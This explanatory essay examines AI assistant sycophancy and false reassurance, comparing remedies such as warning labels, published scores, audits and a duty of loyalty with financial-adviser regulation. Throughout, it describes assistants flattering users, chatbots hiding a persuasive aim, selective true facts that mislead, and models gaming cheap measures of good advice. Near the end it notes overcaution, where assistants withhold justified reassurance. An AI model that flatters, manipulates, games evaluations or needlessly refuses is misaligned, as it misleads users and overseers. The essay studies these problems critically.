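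People may be using disagreement as their test for bias, which would make them miss sycophancy almost every time. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which chatbots supported or questioned people's political views. Participants saw the supportive chatbots as unbiased and the others as highly biased.

Some users recognise sycophancy in AI assistants. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users grew suspicious of gushing praise. Others tested the assistant by proposing a deliberately bad business plan, pretending to be someone else, or asking another company's model the same question. To get franker answers, users wrote standing instructions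 telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or worded questions without revealing which answer they hoped for.

The study didn't test whether these tricks worked, and people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it. Neutral wording can also leave out useful context. The 63-year-old investor could ask for the arguments for and against selling shares in a crash, without mentioning that she wants to sell. But if she leaves out everything personal, the assistant won't know that she retires in two years.

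### What warnings change

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. But when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue and the instruction to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

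Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result from a vaguer warning. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about 48%, an average reduction of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Revealing which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

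In both studies the chatbot tried to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic assistant supports what they already think. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI that took their side. Some saw no label, and some saw a label that only identified the chatbot as AI. Others read that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", with or without a further warning that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

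The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their stated likelihood of using it again, but didn't make them feel less understood or cared for. The warnings also didn't clearly make people less sure that they had been right, or more willing to make amends.

The paper's title overstates its results. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with margins of error extending to 0.19 and 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore can't rule out a benefit of 0.15, which they had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. The effect on how objective the AI seemed was only slightly larger, at 0.11. The experiment does show that any protection was small.

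| Experiment | What the AI did | What the warning revealed | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | That it was an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | Its aim and instructions | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Mostly argued against the user's view | That AI can be told to persuade | Cut by about half |
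| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side | That it may agree with users who are wrong | Small or none |

One explanation for the difference is that people welcome a reason to resist arguments against their views, but not arguments that support them. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that people who already favoured the policy reacted differently to the disclosure. The subject may matter more. Being told that you behaved well is more personal than being told that a housing policy is sound, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having an AI agree with some users and disagree with others on the same subject, and giving both groups the same warning.

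Warnings can also make people reject good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less successful at changing their minds if they had read that it was biased against their party. A warning about sycophancy might similarly make honest reassurance fail. If a healthy man who fears he has cancer reads that the assistant tells people what they want to hear, he has a reason to disbelieve it when it correctly explains that his symptoms are harmless.

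A warning that appears only beside a suspect answer might avoid some of this damage. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested alerts that appeared when an AI used manipulative tactics. One version made people less likely to comply, although they reported no greater awareness of the manipulation. The experiment was small, with about 150 participants split into five groups. A company would also need a reliable way to detect sycophancy before it could issue such alerts.

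### What a published score could add

The argument for publishing a measure of an assistant's slant is that users who know its size can correct for it, as they do in Conlon and Schwardmann's model. The model covers forecasts, but users could also use a published score to judge how much weight to give an assistant's agreement when they are deciding what to do.

Suppose the investor is 70% sure that she should sell, and that the assistant agrees with 95% of users who are right. If it also agrees with 10% of users who are wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to

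(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 96%.

If the assistant agrees with 60% of users who are wrong, her confidence should rise to only 79%. If it agrees with 95% of them, her confidence should stay at 70%, because its agreement is no evidence that she is right. A score could therefore give her a reason to get a second opinion, but it couldn't replace the information a franker assistant would have given her.

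A single agreement rate wouldn't be enough for this calculation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the baseline model agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one test, compared with 54.8% for the version told to put accuracy first. Outside such a test, an assistant might agree with 72% of its users because it flatters them or because 72% of them are right. The useful figure is how often it agrees with users who are wrong. To measure that, a company needs questions with known answers, which are easier to write about drug doses than about changing careers.

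Each subject would also need its own score. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute found more sycophancy about hobbies and social relationships than about medical topics. Models were also more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, so an average score would understate the risk for those users. Every score would need updating whenever the company changed the model.

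Even an accurate score doesn't reveal which answers are slanted. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports on a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in which perfectly logical users could become convinced of something false. Neither warning users about sycophancy nor restricting the chatbot to true statements solved the problem. A chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention, and a user who knows it does this still can't tell what it has left out. The danger should be smaller with an assistant that also mentions facts on the other side, as Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline AI did.

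Users would learn less from a disclosed training objective than from a measured rate of sycophancy. They couldn't tell how far an assistant's answers lean toward reassurance just from knowing that the company trained it on ratings, because that depends on the raters and on what else the company rewarded. Disclosing the objective could still help an outside auditor decide what to test. No published experiment seems to have shown users either the objective or the rate, so the case for disclosing them rests on theory and on the mixed results of simpler warnings.

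### Clients who want the comfort

All of this assumes that the client wants to correct for the bias. A woman waiting a week for biopsy results may only want to feel calmer until they arrive. She has good reason to ignore the disclosure, because reminding herself that the assistant comforts everyone would take away the comfort without giving her anything to act on.

Some users clearly value an agreeable assistant. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the Reddit discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% was negative, though their method, counting words from a list, is crude. Its defenders included people coping with trauma or isolation. Most people who chose the sycophantic AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* seem to have wanted to feel understood rather than to get better advice. Warnings would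 do little to discourage them, since the people Ibrahim and colleagues warned felt just as understood as everyone else.

But people can want comfort without wanting a false answer. The woman waiting for her results may want kindness now and the plain truth when she has to choose a treatment. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who had decisions to make, didn't prefer the more sycophantic assistant. And giving people what they ask for doesn't always comfort them. One Reddit user with anxiety complained that ChatGPT made the anxiety worse by supplying statistics about illnesses on request. The objection is therefore strongest when the client has nothing to decide. The investor has a decision to make, and if she ignores a warning because the answer feels good, she could have less money throughout her retirement.

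A label that users ignore could still help them if it changed what companies do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the explicit warnings said they were less likely to return, though the drop was small (0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations) and people don't always do what they say they will. Even so, a company that competes for daily users might rather make its assistant less sycophantic than display the warning.

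## Changing what advisers and AI companies are rewarded for

Disclosure doesn't change an adviser's incentives. Governments have also tried to change those incentives by banning commissions, giving advisers a legal duty to their clients, and basing part of hospitals' pay on patients' ratings. Research on these policies can show whether advice became less biased, because it covers prices, sales and ratings, but it doesn't measure whether advisers became less likely to agree with or reassure people.

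The right remedy depends on why the advice is bad. An adviser may earn more from a worse recommendation, or raters may reward inaccurate answers because they can't tell the answers are wrong. Users may check only the answers that surprise them, or clients may want comfort and leave an adviser who doesn't offer it. The table shows which of these causes each remedy could address.

| Remedy | Adviser profits from worse advice | Raters can't judge accuracy | Users check only surprises | Clients want comfort |
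|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission ban | Yes | No | No | No |
| Legal duty of loyalty | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ratings after the outcome | No | Yes, if the outcome is visible | Partly | Partly |
| Accuracy tests that can block a release | No | Yes, if answers are known | Yes | Partly |
| Independent audits by subject | Partly | Yes, if answers are known | Yes | Partly |

### Banning commissions

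At the end of 2012 Britain banned investment companies from paying commission to financial advisers, so clients had to pay for advice themselves. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell and sales of those that had paid little or none rose, according to the financial regulator's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (FCA, 2014). Much of this happened around the time the ban began, so other trends probably don't explain all of it. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but advisers seem to have raised their own charges, and the review could not establish whether clients paid less in total.

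Critics of such bans warn of an "advice gap", in which people who won't pay a visible fee go without help. The 2014 review found little sign of one, since most advisers could still take on clients, although some people decided that advice wasn't worth the price once they could see what it was. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. But the average advised customer had more than £150,000 under advice, and 37% of people with more than £10,000 to invest held all of it in cash. Some of these cash holders may be like the nervous savers in *Money Doctors*, who would gain most from a calming adviser. However, most people who hadn't sought full advice said they didn't need it, so fear may explain only a few cases.

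The 2020 evaluation also cites a rise in the share of satisfied clients from 48% to 56% as a sign that the market was improving. But clients who can't judge their advice may be just as satisfied when it is poor.

The Netherlands banned commissions in 2013, after a scandal over investments sold as insurance. Hanzo van Beusekom, a board member of the Dutch regulator, told the European Parliament that the country had tried greater transparency first and found it ineffective (*Speech bij AFM Board member Hanzo van Beusekom*). He credited the ban with cutting costs. The average share fund in the Netherlands cost 0.57% a year, compared with 1.47% across the European Union. But he also put the average commission at 0.7% a year, so most of that 0.9-point gap could be the cost of advice moving from the fund's charges to a separate bill.

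The Dutch finance minister wrote in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house of parliament, that it was almost impossible to isolate the ban's effects because other measures to improve advice had begun at the same time. Interested parties have been less cautious. *Effects of inducement bans* (2023), by the German fund industry association BVI, reports that households under a ban invested €84 less per person in funds each quarter and earned no better returns. *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022), by the investor campaign group BETTER FINANCE, argues that the official British and Dutch evaluations found no advice gap. ODISSEI's *Consequences of a ban on commission based financial advice* describes a Dutch research project meant to determine whether households gained or lost.

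Australia's ban became mandatory in July 2013 but exempted insurance. The government later capped commissions on life insurance at 60% of the first year's premium and 20% of each later one, and made advisers repay them if the client cancelled within two years. The Australian Treasury's *Quality of Advice Review* (2022) compared advisers' files from before and after the change. The share of advice that met the duty to act in the client's best interests and related rules rose from 37% in 2017 to 58% in 2021, and the share that harmed the client fell from 12% to 7%. Other rules also changed in those years, so the commission changes may not explain all of the improvement.

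Clients can also pay ongoing fees for advice they never receive. ASIC's *Financial advice* (2016), a report by the Australian financial regulator, describes large institutions that charged customers for regular reviews and never carried them out. Some customers paid for advice when they had no adviser. In an earlier survey of firms, about 40% of clients had received no advice or service in the past year. ASIC says that by the end of 2022, six institutions had paid or offered A$4.4 billion in compensation for these fees, an average of about A$2,800 for each of 1.59 million customers.

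Most of these failures began before the ban, so the ban didn't cause them. New rules requiring advisers to send yearly fee statements and ask clients to opt in again helped some firms discover the problem. Customers can't have been paying for comfort from someone they never heard from, so the scandal shows how much money firms can make from inertia alone. The problem hasn't entirely ended. Dew (2024) reports in *ASIC confirms fees for no service still problematic issue* that the regulator was still concerned about such fees.

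### A duty to the client

In the United States, the debate has been about *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. Two studies have measured how this duty affects sales of annuities, which are retirement savings contracts that can later pay an income. The value of a *variable* annuity depends on the investment funds its owner picks. In the years the studies cover, some advisers had the duty, while many brokers only had to recommend something suitable and could pass over a better product that paid them less. Since June 2020, a federal rule called Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary investors.

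Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In April 2015 the Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary duty for brokers who advised on retirement accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of high-expense variable annuities were 52% lower in the first quarter of 2016 than a year earlier, while sales of all variable annuities fell 19%.

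The department didn't issue its final rule until April 2016, and a court struck it down two years later. Insurers and brokers therefore changed what they sold while the rule was only a proposal. A general loss of interest in annuities could explain some of the decline, but not why sales of expensive ones fell so much more.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) made a better comparison in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*. Courts in only some states have ruled that brokers are fiduciaries, so they compared annuity sales by brokers in neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between those states and others. To allow for other differences between the states, they also looked at advisers who had a federal fiduciary duty everywhere. The sales records came from one large company and covered 2013 to 2015.

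Annuities sold by brokers with the duty returned 0.25 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk. On $100,000 invested for 20 years, earning 5.25% a year instead of 5% adds about $13,000. Places where the duty applied also had 16% fewer brokerage firms.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence that some advice improved under the duty beyond what was available before. Opponents argue that the duty merely adds legal and administrative costs, which drive firms out whether their advice is good or bad, but costs alone would eliminate some kinds of advice without producing better advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that costs caused most of the departures, and that firms facing a penalty for bad advice usually found it more profitable to improve than to leave. In simulations for the version of their paper published in 2025, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

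Unlike ratings, the duty can work even when clients don't spot bad advice as they receive it. A client who loses money can complain or sue, and may learn only then what the adviser owed her. Even an unsuccessful case is expensive for the adviser. But the duty helps only clients who eventually notice a loss.

The duty also shifted sales from variable annuities to fixed indexed ones, which protect savers when markets fall. These clients may have ended up with a better investment and less to worry about, but the study did not measure worry.

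### Why calm can survive a change in pay

Banning commissions improves advice only if advisers would recommend something better without them. In *Costly Financial Advice*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero doubt that they would. They attribute most of the differences in what Canadian advisers earned from their recommendations to differences in the advisers' beliefs, and warn that switching to fees may not improve the advice.

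Even an adviser who knows a client needs a warning has a financial reason to reassure her instead. Suppose he charges a flat $2,000 a year and expects her to stay for ten more years. If a frank warning makes her 5 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs him $1,000 on average and earns him nothing. Banning commissions wouldn't change this calculation, or remove the pandering described in *Money Doctors*, where the manager's income comes from fees that clients pay willingly.

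A fiduciary duty covers slightly more, because an adviser can breach it by giving false reassurance when the client loses money. But a client who feels comfortable in a mediocre fund for 20 years may never find grounds to sue.

### Paying hospitals for satisfied patients

Medicare went further than most employers by tying some of its payments to patient satisfaction. In October 2012 it began withholding 1% of its basic payments to most American hospitals, a share later raised to 2%, and redistributing the money according to a score. Patient surveys made up 30% of that score at first and 25% later, so they eventually determined only about half a percent of the payments.

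The surveys included questions about how often staff had controlled the patient's pain and how often they had done everything they could to help with it. During the opioid epidemic, doctors complained that these questions rewarded them for prescribing addictive painkillers. From October 2017, Medicare stopped counting the questions towards payments. It replaced them with questions about how staff talked about pain, then dropped those in 2019. Officials said they knew of no study showing that the original questions had increased prescribing. The episode therefore shows that tying payments to patient satisfaction can lose doctors' trust, but it doesn't show that these payments harmed patients.

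The payments may not have done much good either. In 2017 Irene Papanicolas and colleagues reported that patients' ratings had improved modestly, but found no evidence that the payments caused the improvement. Half a percent of revenue, spread over a whole hospital, is a weak incentive for any one doctor or nurse. A satisfaction reward in AI training acts directly on the model's answers, so the hospitals' experience doesn't show that a small reward would be harmless in AI training.

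### What a worried user is worth

AI companies earn money in several ways, and each gives them a different reason to please users. As an invented example, suppose a worried user sends 300 messages a month instead of 30, and each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. If she pays a flat $20 subscription, the extra messages cut the company's monthly margin from $19.70 to $17. If she pays nothing and advertisers pay 2 cents a message, they raise it from 30 cents to $3. Charging her 2 cents a message would raise the margin by the same amount, but she would see the bill and might stop.

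A subscription gives a company a strong reason to keep the customer, though no reason to prolong a conversation. If comforting her persuades her to stay another month, the company receives another $17.

Advertising could also bring back the conflict of interest that commission bans were meant to remove. A brokerage might pay to appear beside an answer about whether to sell shares, and would presumably pay more if the answer encouraged trading. When OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that the ads wouldn't influence answers. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Both companies also sell subscriptions and charge businesses by the amount of text their models process. Nobody seems to have compared sycophancy or false reassurance across assistants with different funding, so the case for preferring one business model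 rests on reasoning about incentives.

### Asking again later

Hindsight ratings made the shopping chatbots more useful in experiments. To use real outcomes instead of simulated ones, a company would have to contact people again after they had acted. Anderson and colleagues propose following up days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate assistants and later, if the measures prove sound, to train them. They also want companies to offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term wellbeing, which people could choose and overrule.

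In one of their examples, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a romantic interest's silence means anything, and it keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. This harm wouldn't show up in a rating of any single answer.

The cheapest way to catch an AI adviser favoring reassurance over accuracy is to score each answer for signs that psychologists associate with good outcomes, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive method is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how much users regretted them afterwards. The cheaper methods are easier to game, because an assistant could learn to produce the signs of good advice without giving good advice.

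Follow-up surveys also miss people. Suppose 20% of users regret following the advice, but only 5% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of everyone else. The company would see a regret rate of 11%. It could make the figure look even better by asking after three days, before anything had gone wrong, or by asking whether people felt happy with their decision. Questions about facts, such as whether the user sold her shares and when she bought them back, would be harder to manipulate but more intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that privacy is a serious problem and suggest collecting as little as possible, with permission. Asking permission would leave out many people who mainly want comfort, since they have little reason to choose a mode that might challenge them.

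Regulators have trouble measuring outcomes too. In Britain, some advisers on pension transfers used to be paid only if the client went ahead, which gave them a reason to recommend transferring. The Financial Conduct Authority banned this. Its *Evaluation Paper 25/1* examines the effects of the ban but doesn't fully assess whether the advice became more suitable, because suitability is "difficult and costly to measure". Regulators would struggle even more to assess chatbot advice, which covers far more kinds of questions.

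Australian law offers a more modest model, requiring a company that issues a financial product to define which customers it suits, monitor how they fare, and reconsider the product or how it is sold if they do badly. A similar rule could require an AI company to state which decisions its assistant is fit to advise on and to investigate complaints about that advice. The company might respond by defining the suitable uses so narrowly that they excluded almost every real user.

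### Tests and audits

A company can act sooner by testing a model before release and holding it back if it fails. After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to do this for sycophancy. A test for false reassurance would need cases where the comforting answer is right as well as cases where it is wrong. Otherwise a model could pass by never reassuring anyone, for example by telling every user to see a doctor.

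Such tests have to be large. If false reassurance rose from 5% of answers to 7%, a company would need about 2,200 questions for each version of the model to have a good chance of noticing. It would need as many again for each subject it checked separately. Doctors can write and mark medical cases, though at some expense, but most career questions have no agreed answer to mark against.

A minimum standard also leaves the company free to choose the most pleasing version that meets it. If the pass mark is 90%, a very popular model that is 91% accurate will beat a less popular one that is 95% accurate. Stephen Sedgwick's 2017 review of pay in Australian banks, which the Quality of Advice Review quotes, described the same weakness in bonuses. Staff had to behave acceptably to earn a bonus, but its size depended on sales, so they could conclude that "only sales matter". To avoid this weakness in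 AI advisers, the company would also have to weigh accuracy when choosing among the models that pass.

Outside auditors could check answers that users wouldn't think to question. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, companies gain from sycophancy because users mostly check answers that surprise them, and an auditor who picked answers at random would weaken that incentive. But when all answers are equally likely to be checked, the model predicts that companies will exaggerate instead. Auditors would therefore need to penalise answers that are too far from the user's view as well as those that are too close.

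A company could prepare a model for the questions it expects, or change the model after the audit. Auditors could make this harder by using ordinary accounts and new questions, much as the actors in Boston visited financial advisers without revealing who they were. The Australian regulator did something similar in 2006, and found that advice that clearly or probably broke the rules was about six times as common when the adviser's pay created a conflict. But a new account has no history, and the tests of financial questions showed that some models give worse answers when given a user's preferences. Auditors would have to build up realistic histories first, which takes time and money. Someone other than the company being audited would also need to pay them.

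### The law in late 2026

Most rules for advisers cover a licensed person or a particular kind of product. A 1940 American law requires investment advisers to be loyal to their clients, but it isn't settled when a general-purpose chatbot that discusses someone's savings counts as an adviser. In Australia, most personal financial advice must come from a qualified adviser with a duty to the client, while general information carries lighter obligations. American regulators decide whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, though people can still ask it whether a lump is dangerous.

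In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rule wouldn't have covered a chatbot company that was neither a broker nor an adviser, and the commission withdrew it in June 2025.

General consumer law is broader, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2025 a large group of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", warned that these might break state laws, and asked for safety tests and independent audits. Neither the investigation nor the letter sets a standard for accurate advice. *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*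 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that several states, including Tennessee and Oregon, had passed their own AI laws by March, and that the White House wanted Congress to replace such laws with a national policy.

Lawmakers could instead give AI companies a duty of loyalty when their assistants offer personal advice. The best evidence that this might work comes from the annuity studies, in which brokers sold better products when they had such a duty. Conversations with an assistant also leave a written record, which would make it easier to show what the assistant told the user. It would still be hard to prove that the assistant's answer caused a user's loss, especially if every sentence in it was true.

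The duty would add costs, as it did for brokers, and large companies could bear them more easily than small ones. A company might try to avoid the duty by labelling everything its assistant says as general information. It might also make the assistant more cautious than users need, because someone who stays at home with a heart attack after a chatbot reassured him is probably more likely to sue than someone who spends a night in an emergency department over a harmless pain. ChatGPT Health already advised almost two-thirds of the test patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. If the duty were enforced only through lawsuits, companies could reduce false reassurance by making their assistants withhold justified reassurance too.
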